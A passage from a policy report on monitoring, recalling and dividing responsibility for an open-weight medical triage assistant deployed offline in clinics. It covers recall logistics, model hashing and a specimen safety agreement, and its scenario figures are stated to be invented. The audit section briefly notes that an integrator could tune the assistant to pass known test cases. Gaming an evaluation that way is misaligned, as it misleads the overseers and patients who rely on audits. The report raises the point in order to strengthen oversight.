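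Ren and colleagues found that 2.1% of standalone software products had a recall, compared with 12.1% of products that combine software and equipment. Standalone software has no battery or probe to fail, and a company can fix it with an update that it never labels a recall. Lee and colleagues left such updates out of their count. The 2.1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a tool like the triage assistant would need correcting.

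In Lee and colleagues' data, 43.4% of recalls began within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared in the same way. This is a good reason for the ministry to watch the assistant most closely in its first year. Devices with no reported clinical validation were also more likely to have a recall, though this doesn't prove that better testing would have prevented the recalls.

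Finishing a recall can take much longer. When Lee and colleagues ended their study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. Some may have been waiting only for paperwork. But these recalls were carried out by known companies with customer records and a regulator, while a developer of open weights may have no customer records.

### What Google's licence can do to an offline copy

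Under the terms for its health models, Google "may update" the models. This wording allows Google to issue a fix but doesn't require it to do so or to tell anyone that a fix exists.

Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes the use breaks the terms. It can do this on its own servers by closing an account, but not on an offline phone in a village, because the weights are only numbers and contain no program that contacts Google.

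If Google ends the agreement, the user must also delete every copy and derivative in its possession or control. But Google can end the agreement only if the user breaches its terms or under the clause about Google's status as manufacturer. A dangerous fault isn't a ground in itself, so if Google discovered that MedGemma understated danger signs in a dozen languages, it could warn a ministry that had followed the terms, but it couldn't use the termination clause to make the ministry stop using the model.

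Deletion could also hinder investigators, who need the exact version that failed. The terms make no exception for keeping one copy as evidence, so a ministry should try to negotiate an exception with Google before it needs one.

The clause wouldn't cover every copy either. A charity that got the assistant from a neighbouring clinic has its own copy, which the ministry doesn't control. The charity accepted Google's terms by using the model, but Google would have to know about the charity to enforce them. Anyone who passes the model on must label any files they have changed, but doesn't have to keep a list of recipients or forward safety warnings.

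The integrator has more practical power than Google because it writes the app. It could require the app to connect to the ministry's server every 90 days to keep working, which would give the ministry a regular chance to correct or withdraw the app. But a clinic cut off by a flood might lose the assistant when it most needed it. A skilled user could also copy the weights out of the app. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes safeguards that come alongside open weights as trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

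### Finding every copy

To recall a file, someone first has to recognise it. Exact copies are easy to recognise because they all have the same cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, but changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. Abraham and Bucknall describe how Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each version by its hash so that a tester can later check that the version hasn't changed.

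A hash doesn't show that two different files are related. The shortened hashes below are invented.

| File | Made from | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's original weights | | 7c1e |
| Integrator's fine-tuned version | 7c1e | a94b |
| Compressed file for phones | a94b | 03df |
| Charity's further fine-tuning | 03df | e612 |

If the developer warned users about 7c1e, a clinic that searched its phones for that code would find nothing, even though its assistant came from those weights. A model bill of materials records the missing information, shown in the middle column, by listing the base model, fine-tuning, compression, prompt and software behind a tool, with a hash for each. The clinic could use this list to trace 03df back to a94b and then to 7c1e.

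This depends on everyone in the chain keeping the list. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) warns that attribution weakens each time someone downloads, changes and re-uploads a model. Other accounts have already re-uploaded MedGemma 1.5 to Hugging Face, on pages such as *MedGemma 1.5 model card* and *medgemma 1.5 4b it*. A hash search could find these copies if the files are unaltered, but it wouldn't reveal who had downloaded them.

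Developers can also hide an identifying signal in a model's weights or output so they can recognise models derived from it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that such signals are harder to maintain in open models than in hosted ones. It also suggests that developers monitor public websites for derivatives, but this wouldn't find a copy on a clinic's phone.

The ministry needs a register that links each phone to a clinic, a contact person, its current files and the date it last connected. AFDO's *RRT Best Practices Manual* (2025) describes a food industry method that could help with copies outside the register. In a "sub-recall", a company's customers pass the recall notice on to their own customers. The manual limits the term to products that nobody has changed. A clinic that gave the assistant to a charity could pass on a notice in the same way, but if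 the charity has fine-tuned the assistant, someone has to test the new version to find out whether it has the fault.

### A recall of the triage assistant

Suppose the ministry has three phones in each of its 400 clinics. The 80 clinics that use the affected language then have 240 of the 1,200 phones. Last year the ministry also gave the compressed file to a neighbouring country, which runs it in 150 clinics under another name and with a different prompt.

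The engineer first records the hash of the faulty file, 03df, and tests older versions. An earlier 8-bit version fails four of 400 danger-sign cases, compared with 20 for the current 4-bit one. The ministry had replaced it because it was too slow on cheap phones, but some clinics could go back to it.

An official then has to decide whether to act. If the decision needs a minister's signature and takes a working week, the assistant will understate about five more danger signs in the meantime, so the ministry should name someone in advance who can stop the assistant the same day.

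Next, staff call the 80 clinics and text all 400, because a woman who speaks the affected language may visit any of them. The text gives the version code and tells midwives not to use the assistant in that language. It also tells them to refer any pregnant woman with a severe headache, blurred vision or bleeding.

The integrator then sends a settings file that turns the language off. The file is only a few kilobytes, so it can get through a connection too weak for a new model of several gigabytes. Suppose the 240 phones receive it as follows.

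| When the phone receives the correction | Phones |
|---|---|
| By the end of working day 2 | 144 |
| By the end of working day 10 | 72 |
| By the end of working day 30, from a supervisor with a memory card | 24 |

The fault occurs about once a working day across all 240 phones. If staff use the phones equally, the number of understated danger signs before the last phone is corrected is

(2 × 1) + (8 × 0.4) + (20 × 0.1) = 7.2

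Without a recall, there would be 30 errors in the same period. If the calls reach every clinic by the end of the first day and four in five midwives follow the advice, the number falls to about two. So quick phone calls prevent many of the errors that would occur while the clinics wait for the software.

The ministry also has to look for women the assistant has already rated wrongly. If the faulty version has been in use for 60 working days, there may be about 60 such women. Staff can search the logs for entries that were rated routine but mention a danger sign, and call those women, starting with any who are still pregnant or recently gave birth. If the logs are on offline phones, someone has to collect them first.

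To confirm the recall has worked, the ministry requests the new version code from every phone. If 228 phones send it and 12 don't, a supervisor has to look for the 12, which may be broken, lost or still in use somewhere without a connection. The supervisor should also enter a test case on a few of the corrected phones, because the new code shows that the settings arrived but not that they work.

The ministry has no authority over the neighbouring country's clinics, so it can only send the hash and the 20 failed cases and let that country decide what to do. The version code on the screen won't help if it combines the weights with the prompt, because the two countries use different prompts. Engineers there have to compare the hash of the weights alone, then run the cases with their own prompt.

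The fault may do even more harm there. If 120 of the 150 clinics use the affected language and see as many patients, the assistant would understate 1.5 danger signs a day at the same error rate. Turning off the language would also leave most of the 150 clinics without the assistant.

The neighbouring country may have given the weights to a charity that fine-tuned them and kept no record of their source. A public warning might be the only way to reach that charity. According to FindLaw, American rules reserve public warnings for urgent cases where other measures seem inadequate, and this would be such a case. The warning should tell women to keep going to the clinic, because otherwise it could frighten away those who most need care.

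### When withdrawal could do more harm

González and colleagues write that an AI product whose performance has deteriorated must be withdrawn from routine use until it is updated. That makes sense in a hospital where radiologists can read the scans themselves, but in a village clinic the person who takes over may have had only a few weeks' training.

Over 20 working days, about 400 women with danger signs describe them in the affected language, and the assistant understates the seriousness of about 20 cases. The staff miss rates below are invented.

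| Who rates the women without the assistant | Share of danger signs missed | Cases missed in 20 working days | Effect of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced midwife | 2% | 8 | 12 fewer missed |
| Newly trained health worker | 15% | 60 | 40 more missed |

By this simple comparison, withdrawal helps only if staff on their own miss fewer than 5% of danger signs. An experienced midwife would also catch some of the assistant's mistakes, so the case for withdrawal is weaker in her clinic than the table suggests. The ministry can estimate how often staff miss danger signs on their own by giving a sample of them the written danger-sign cases without the assistant.

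Measures short of full withdrawal can remove much of the risk.

| Measure | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|
| Warn staff but leave the assistant unchanged | Staff may forget or never see the warning |
| Treat every mention of certain symptoms as urgent | More unnecessary referrals, and unusual wordings get through |
| Send every routine rating in the language to a nurse | Needs many nurses |
| Turn off the language | Those patients get no help, and staff may translate for the assistant instead |
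| Return to the earlier 8-bit version | Slow on cheap phones, and its old faults come back |
| Withdraw the assistant everywhere | The 320 unaffected clinics lose it too |

Sending routine ratings to a nurse would quickly become unworkable, though it sounds safest. If the assistant rates 90% of the 2,000 daily consultations as routine, nurses would have 1,800 cases to review each day. At five minutes each, that is 150 hours of work, enough to occupy about 19 nurses for eight hours.

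A fixed rule for certain symptoms is more practical. If 60 consultations a day across 80 clinics mention a severe headache, blurred vision or bleeding, and 20 of those women are in danger, the rule causes at most 40 unnecessary referrals a day. The engineer should run the 400 test cases with the rule switched on, because a list of words in the local language will miss some spellings and expressions.

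For this fault, the ministry could reasonably turn off the language in clinics where an experienced midwife can take over, and use the fixed rule elsewhere until phones receive a better file. But the integrator can make either change with a small settings file only if it built both options into the app before launch. Otherwise the clinics need a new version of the app, and those with the worst connections will probably get it last.

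## How responsibility could be divided

The integrator compressed the file, and compression caused the triage fault. The ministry can't determine from this who should phone the 80 clinics, who owes a harmed woman compensation or whether anyone behaved badly. People use the word "responsible" for all of these, and arguments about open weights often switch between these meanings.

### What "responsible" can mean

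Causal responsibility concerns who contributed to the harm, including the integrator and whoever bought phones with too little memory for a better file. Legal responsibility concerns who must answer to a regulator or a court, which may be a ministry that put its name on the app but never handled the file. Moral responsibility concerns blame, which depends on what someone knew, what they could easily have found out and what they did next. An integrator that never tested the compressed file in the local language deserves more blame than one that tested it on 300 danger-sign cases and missed a rarer fault.

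The duty to do a task is separate from having caused the problem or being to blame for it. A lifeguard has to rescue a swimmer even if she didn't cause the trouble. So a developer that answers a report with "we didn't cause this" may be right and still have a duty to warn people. Blame is also a poor basis for allocating work, because the firm at fault may be bankrupt by the time a midwife reports a problem.

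Economists who study accident law suggest assigning each precaution to whoever can take it at the lowest cost. This works well for the tasks here, provided someone else can pay for them. An engineer at the integrator can compare the compressed file with the original in about a day, while a funder would have to hire someone to do it.

In *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), its guidance on large models that handle text and images, WHO opposes making one party responsible for everything. It accepts that a developer may not be answerable for every use of a general model, but considers it equally wrong to burden only the firms and health services downstream, which took no part in building the model and may not understand its limits. WHO wants governments to set the duties in law. Where the law does not specify them, the developer and the integrator can agree on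 them in a contract.

In Britain, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare received 761 responses to its call for evidence. Respondents preferred shared accountability to individual responsibility, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). One public body suggested that manufacturers should design transparent and robust systems, health services should deploy them safely, and clinicians should remain accountable for their own judgement. That division does not obviously cover a developer that publishes weights and leaves others to build the device.

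Sharing responsibility can also leave a task unassigned. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, write that in the United States it is unclear who should set the rules for medical AI, validate the models and pay when things go wrong. A ministry with less money and fewer lawyers can hardly expect to settle these questions without deliberate effort.

### Responsibility follows control

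The simplest position gives the health authority nearly all the work. The argument has four steps:

1. Once someone has copied the weights, only the health authority and its integrator can change the tool or stop its use.
2. The health authority runs the clinics, so it can also find out what happened to the patients.
3. Whoever can prevent a harm should have the duty to prevent it.
4. The health authority should therefore detect faults, decide what to do and carry out recalls.

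WHO reports that some of the largest technology companies quietly lobbied officials, including in the EU, to focus oversight on risky applications rather than the underlying models. The companies argued that regulating the models would shift the whole burden to developers. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but this doesn't make their argument wrong.

WHO counts a health ministry as a possible "deployer", its word for the organisation that puts a tool into service. If a deployer gets a clear warning and still offers the model in an unsuitable setting, WHO wants the deployer to answer for the resulting harm. A deployer may also have to suspend a dangerous tool even when no law requires it to.

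The third step is weak because a party can prevent only the harm it knows about. The ministry can turn off a language in a day, but if a researcher abroad found the same fault in the original weights last spring, the ministry wouldn't learn of it by controlling its phones. A defender of the position could reply that the ministry only needs to know that the assistant fails, which 59 test cases would show in five hours, but this works only for faults that somebody has thought to test. Control is therefore a strong reason to let the ministry decide when to stop the tool, but a much weaker reason to make it find every fault alone.

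Few health ministries have the staff to monitor these models. WHO notes that regulators in poorer countries already lack resources and struggle to keep up with medicines. Even in Britain, the real test would be whether the health service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI, Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation said in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The foundation did research for the Commission.

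Critics also doubt that a ministry can police its own tool. A minister who publicly launched the assistant has good reason to disbelieve the first reports of harm, and the officials who read those reports depend on the minister for promotion. Defenders usually reply that ministries already investigate deaths in their own hospitals, and that a minister, unlike a foreign company, answers to voters. This is a fair point in a country with a free press and an assertive parliament, but a weak one elsewhere.

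Britain has a mild form of the problem because the MHRA, which regulates medical devices, is an agency of the same department that oversees the health service in England. The Commission recommended stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. It also wants the public to be able to search for safety information about particular AI devices, including adverse incidents, so outsiders could see whether the regulator had acted. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. It's too early to know whether any of them work.

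WHO proposes that independent third parties audit tools in large-scale use and publish the results broken down by user group, such as by age or disability. For the triage assistant, the results should also be broken down by language. Such an audit could take only about 25 hours of a clinician's time for each language. A medical school could do the work, or two neighbouring ministries could test each other's tools. The auditor should write new cases each time, since an integrator that has seen the old ones can tune the assistant to pass them.

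The Commission also proposes staged authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model starts under close supervision and has to perform well before it is used more widely. Suppose the ministry began with eight of the clinics that use the affected language, and clinicians checked all 200 daily consultations. They would have a 95% chance of encountering the triage fault within 30 working days. The checking would take about 500 hours, but the ministry would learn of the fault before it had promised the assistant to the whole country and a minister had that promise to defend.

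### A developer's duty to receive reports and warn

One reason to give the developer a continuing duty is that tools built on the same weights can inherit the same faults. The developer also knows the base model best and may have the email addresses of people who downloaded it. Reading a report and posting a warning is a small burden compared with the harm that a warning could prevent, and someone who made a thing that is causing harm should help others avoid it if they can do so easily. The developer should therefore receive reports, check them against the original weights and warn users, but it need not watch clinics or repair other people's derivatives.

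If the developer finds a fault in the base model and reports it, integrators don't each have to discover it themselves. For example, if 40 of MedGemma's derivatives were triage tools for the same language, and each integrator had to discover a base fault with its own 300 cases, clinicians would spend 25 hours on each tool, or 1,000 hours in total. The developer could find the fault in 25 hours and tell everyone. The integrators would still have to test their own changes, but they would know where to look.

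WHO comes close to this position. It holds that a developer that intends its model for health care has "specific responsibilities that only it can satisfy". WHO says a developer that doesn't want medical users can refuse to license the model to them or block medical questions. Blocking works only while the model stays on the developer's servers. WHO acknowledges that developers will have difficulty monitoring open models, but insists that the benefits of openness don't remove the need for regulation.

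The most common objection is that new duties would discourage open release. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the risk of liability for what others do with open-source software may put developers off contributing. WHO worried in 2024 that open models might not last if the big companies stopped releasing them, since most were then based on a single Meta model. Open models now also come from Google, Qwen, Mistral and others, so one company's withdrawal would do less damage.

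The EU faced a similar dispute over its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected products. Open-source programmers objected to early drafts that seemed to treat them like manufacturers. The final Act created a category with lighter duties, the "open-source software steward". *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (The Art of Service) defines a steward as an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) gives as examples foundations, non-profits and companies that don't directly sell the software.

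The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires a steward to have a documented security policy that others can verify. The policy must cover how developers handle vulnerabilities and encourage them to report new ones voluntarily. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, adds that stewards must report vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities. The last column below suggests how these duties could be adapted to medical models and is not a statement of law.

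| Subject | Manufacturer under the Act | Steward under the Act | Possible rule for a model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the finished product | Full duties | None | None for tools that others build |
| Handling flaws | Must have a process | Must have a written policy | Publish an address and a time limit for replies |
| Reporting | Must report exploited security holes | Must report them if it takes part in development | Warn users of confirmed clinical faults |
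| CE mark, the EU's sign of compliance | Must attach it | May not attach it | Not needed |
| Penalties | Fines | Orders to correct, but no fines | Orders to correct |

ds9a.nl's *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem* originally criticized the Act, but an update says that the agreed text appears to have substantially addressed its concerns. So lighter duties can satisfy critics of heavier ones. It is harder to say whether they change what developers release. Some provisions began to apply only in September 2026, and the Act comes into full force in December 2027, according to BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's obligations* (2026). Google released Gemma 4 and MedGemma 2 after the EU had adopted the Act, but a company of that size can absorb costs that would deter a university team.

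The steward category as it stands wouldn't cover the triage fault, because it concerns security holes, the Act excludes medical devices, and MedGemma 2's licence isn't open-source. A legislature would have to add a similar category to health law.

Industry and public respondents to the British call for evidence disagreed about regulation in general. Among industry respondents, 65% found the current rules at least somewhat restrictive, while 77% of public respondents found them at least somewhat loose. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages don't measure national opinion.

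One objection to having developers read fault reports is that it creates legal risk. Once a developer knows about a fault, a patient's lawyer can ask why it did nothing, so a cautious legal department might prefer not to accept reports at all. A law could remove part of this risk by stating that receiving a report or issuing a warning doesn't make a developer the manufacturer. The law shouldn't protect a developer that learned of a fault and kept quiet.

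Developers could also receive more reports about other people's apps than they can handle. They could reasonably require the integrator or the ministry to reproduce a failure on the unaltered weights before reporting it.

### Who pays for the monitoring

A ministry buys phones once, but it has to pay people to read reports every year, which it may not be able to afford if it has just lost foreign aid. The funder made the deployment possible and still holds money that the ministry wants. Those who think the funder has a duty here conclude that the grant should require monitoring and pay for it. A requirement without money would only move the cost to the ministry.

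In the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026), chief executive Mark Suzman writes that progress requires data systems that show whom a programme reaches and whom it leaves behind. He also wants to strengthen local capacity and support governments as they set their own priorities. Paying for a count of missed danger signs by language would suit these principles, because it would show whom the assistant fails. But the principles aren't a promise to pay for safety monitoring, and supporting a government's own priorities is hard to combine with a condition that the government doesn't want.

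The sums involved may be small. Suppose the assistant works in six languages and the integrator updates it twice a year.

| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Two rounds of 300 danger-sign cases in six languages | 300 |
| Review of 100 random consultations a month | 100 |
| Review of 200 suspicious "routine" ratings a month | 200 |
| Full-time safety officer | 2,000 |
| Half-time engineer | 1,000 |
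| Total | 3,600 |

At an invented average wage of $10 an hour, monitoring would cost $36,000 a year, or about 1.4 cents for each of the 2.5 million consultations. This estimate leaves out software, supervision and travel to offline clinics, so the real cost would be higher. Even if it were five times higher, monitoring would cost about seven cents a consultation.

Funding can also distort what people report. A funder that has advertised its AI programme may not welcome bad news, and a ministry that fears losing its grant will report less of it. The funder could pay for collecting reports regardless of what they contain, and refuse to measure success by how many there are. This would only partly solve the problem, since officials may still expect a donor to think less of the project after reading about a death.

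A grant can also end while clinics are still using the model. The Gates Foundation's billion-dollar commitment runs for two years, but a clinic can use the same weights for ten. A funder could set aside enough money at the start for five years of monitoring, $180,000 in this example, in an account that the ministry can use only for that purpose.

Some deployments have no foreign funder. India's National Health Authority, for instance, would presumably have to pay from its own budget. Sadki advises governments to invest in their people, workforce and local knowledge, which nobody can sell them. Clinicians who can write realistic danger-sign cases in a local language are one example, and they remain useful when the ministry replaces the model.

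### Pooling reports across borders

Suppose a fault in the base weights leads to one usable report every three months in each of ten countries. If investigators act after three similar reports, a country on its own waits about nine months, while someone who reads all ten countries' reports waits less than a month. National regulators don't see one another's reports by default, and the developer may prefer to doubt the reports. Advocates of pooling therefore want an international body to collect them, as VigiBase does for medicines.

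HealthAI's planned warning system is the closest thing to a shared list of failures. WHO supports international rules for health AI, and insists that rich countries and large technology companies must not write them alone, because the resulting tools could be dangerous or useless elsewhere. But the institutions it mentions are much more ambitious than a shared list, and include a public research agency like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and a global framework like the nuclear arms treaties.

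A pool would be too slow to run a recall. A report might pass from a midwife to her ministry, then to the regulator, the pool and the developer, and each step could take a week. The ministry should act on its own evidence and send the pool a copy. The pool would then be most useful for spotting faults that no single country can recognise.

Whether any of this infringes sovereignty depends on whether foreigners can read a country's records, receive reports its officials have written, or switch off its tools. The objection to reading records is strong, as the Kenyan litigation over health data showed. The objection to a remote switch is at least as strong, because a foreign company or government could use it in a trade dispute to shut down 400 clinics. The objection to receiving a report is much weaker when a clinician has replaced the real patient with an invented one.

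Sharing such reports could even make a ministry more independent, because a ministry that never hears about failures abroad is less able to judge its own model. A critic could answer that if an international body announces that an assistant is unsafe, political pressure may leave the minister no real choice but to withdraw it, even where the alternative is a health worker with a few weeks' training. The countries that report most may also look the most dangerous, as Cameroon did with ivermectin.

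The pool could reduce this risk by publishing faults by base model and language instead of by country, though a language spoken in only one country would still identify that country. The countries that supply the reports would also need a vote on when to publish. WHO's warning about rules that leave out poorer countries applies equally to a database.

### Four hard cases

If the original weights fail 20 of 400 danger-sign cases and only health authorities are monitoring them, each ministry would have to find the fault for itself, and patients would be protected one country at a time. The most useful response would be a warning from the developer, which should name the language and describe the failure. New weights could take months, but an integrator may be able to fix its own tool sooner by fine-tuning it on local cases. WHO suggests that governments could hold developers or integrators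 responsible for false output that neither took steps to correct, but it doesn't say how much they must do. A prompt warning seems a fair minimum. If the developer denies the fault, similar reports from several countries would be hard to dismiss.

The integrator is responsible for a compression fault if the original weights pass the same tests. This follows WHO's rule that the regulatory burden on whoever adapts a model should grow as the changes move beyond the developer's control. If the developer publishes the compressed file itself, as with MedGemma 2's phone build, the developer is responsible for the fault.

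In the recall example, the ministry had also given the compressed file to a neighbouring country. The ministry knows who received the file, knows about the fault, and can easily warn the recipient by phone. The reasons for making a developer warn its users therefore also apply to the ministry.

A developer's duty to monitor a model becomes harder to defend once it ends support. The engineers who built the model may have left, and a permanent duty would burden small teams most. But WHO warns that health systems become vulnerable if nobody maintains a model, or if its developer updates it only for rich countries. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could accept reports for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and give a year's notice before it stops. It could then hand its list of known faults to another organisation willing to act as steward. The steward could publish warnings and fine-tune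 the model, but it couldn't reproduce the original training without the training data. The ministry would still have to decide whether to keep using the model, and a funder might have to pay for the move to another one.

The argument for making whoever controls the tool responsible for monitoring it fails when a ministry suppresses reports, because the party that can stop the tool is also hiding the fault. Neither the developer nor an international pool that accepts reports only from governments receives the reports. The funder could threaten to stop paying, but only if someone tells it about the problem.

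If staff normally send about 200 reports a year on everything from frozen screens to wrong ratings, the ministry should receive about 17 a month, and a month with none would be suspicious. A funder could check the count without reading the reports. A ministry could still keep the count normal by passing on reports of frozen screens and withholding reports of missed danger signs. An independent test would catch that, as would a rule that lets midwives write directly to the regulator or an outside auditor. In a country where the regulator also obeys the minister, the auditor probably has to be abroad, which makes the sovereignty objection hardest to answer. Patients have a claim to know about the danger, and their government can't cancel that claim by calling the danger an internal matter. The claim justifies publishing the failed test cases, which contain no patient data, but not giving foreigners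 the clinic's records or the power to turn the system off.

### A specimen safety agreement

WHO notes that a government's terms for buying a model may be critical in a country without relevant laws or a well-resourced regulator. Britain's Commission also wants contracts between manufacturers and health services to specify the risk controls each side promises, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. One aim is to avoid leaving frontline staff with full responsibility for what happens after launch.

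The agreement below is this report's own synthesis, and no ministry or company has adopted it. It assumes the developer formally gave the weights to the ministry and that a funder supports the project. The deadlines are proposals, and any shorter deadline in national law takes priority.

| Task | Responsible party | Deadline | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 300 danger-sign cases per language on the exact file for the phones | Integrator | Before launch and before any change to the weights, compression or prompt | Funder |
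| Acknowledge a report from staff | Ministry's safety officer | 1 working day | Funder |
| Decide whether to restrict or stop the assistant | Named ministry official | The same day, after a death or three similar reports | Ministry |
| Tell the regulator about a death or serious injury | Legal manufacturer | 2 working days | Legal manufacturer |
| Run the failed cases on the original, fine-tuned and compressed versions | Integrator | 5 working days after the report | Integrator |
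| Check cases that fail on the original weights, and reply | Developer | 10 working days after receiving them | Developer |
| Publish a warning and write to known users | Developer for base faults, integrator for its own changes | 2 working days after confirming the fault | Whoever sends the warning |
| Send phones a safe setting, then a corrected file | Integrator | 2 working days for the setting, 20 for the file | Integrator for its own faults, funder for others |
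| Confirm the correction on every phone | Ministry | 30 working days | Funder |
| Test the assistant independently and publish the results | Auditor from outside the ministry | Once a year, without notice | Funder, in advance |
| Send reports without patient data to an international pool | Regulator | Monthly | Funder |
| Announce the end of support | Developer | 12 months ahead | Developer |
| Keep each released version and its test results | Ministry | Until 5 years after withdrawal | Ministry |

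Under these deadlines, a fault in the base weights could take 17 working days to get from a midwife's report to a public warning. In the triage example, the assistant would understate about 17 danger signs in that time, so the ministry has to decide on restrictions the same day, before anyone knows the cause.

The developer has few tasks, and none of them requires access to a clinic. In return, the agreement should state that doing these tasks doesn't make the developer the manufacturer. A regulator could still disagree, but the clause would at least stop the ministry from using the help against the developer. The ministry also needs the developer's licence to let it keep a faulty version as evidence and, if the developer ends the licence, to give it 90 days to move clinics to another tool.

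If the ministry simply downloaded the weights, it will have no signed agreement with the developer. The integrator should check the developer's pages every week for warnings and publish any fault it finds in the base model. The ministry would have to plan for support to end without notice.

Any health worker should be able to report directly to the regulator or auditor without asking permission, and the ministry should promise not to punish anyone who does. The auditor's contract has to protect its right to publish, because an audit the ministry can veto is of little use when it matters most.

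If the ministry stops passing on reports, the funder should move the monitoring money to the auditor, who can continue to test the assistant from outside. The funder should keep paying for phones and nurses, because cutting off that money would harm patients without stopping the assistant. If the developer misses its deadline, the ministry may publish the failed cases itself and name the model.
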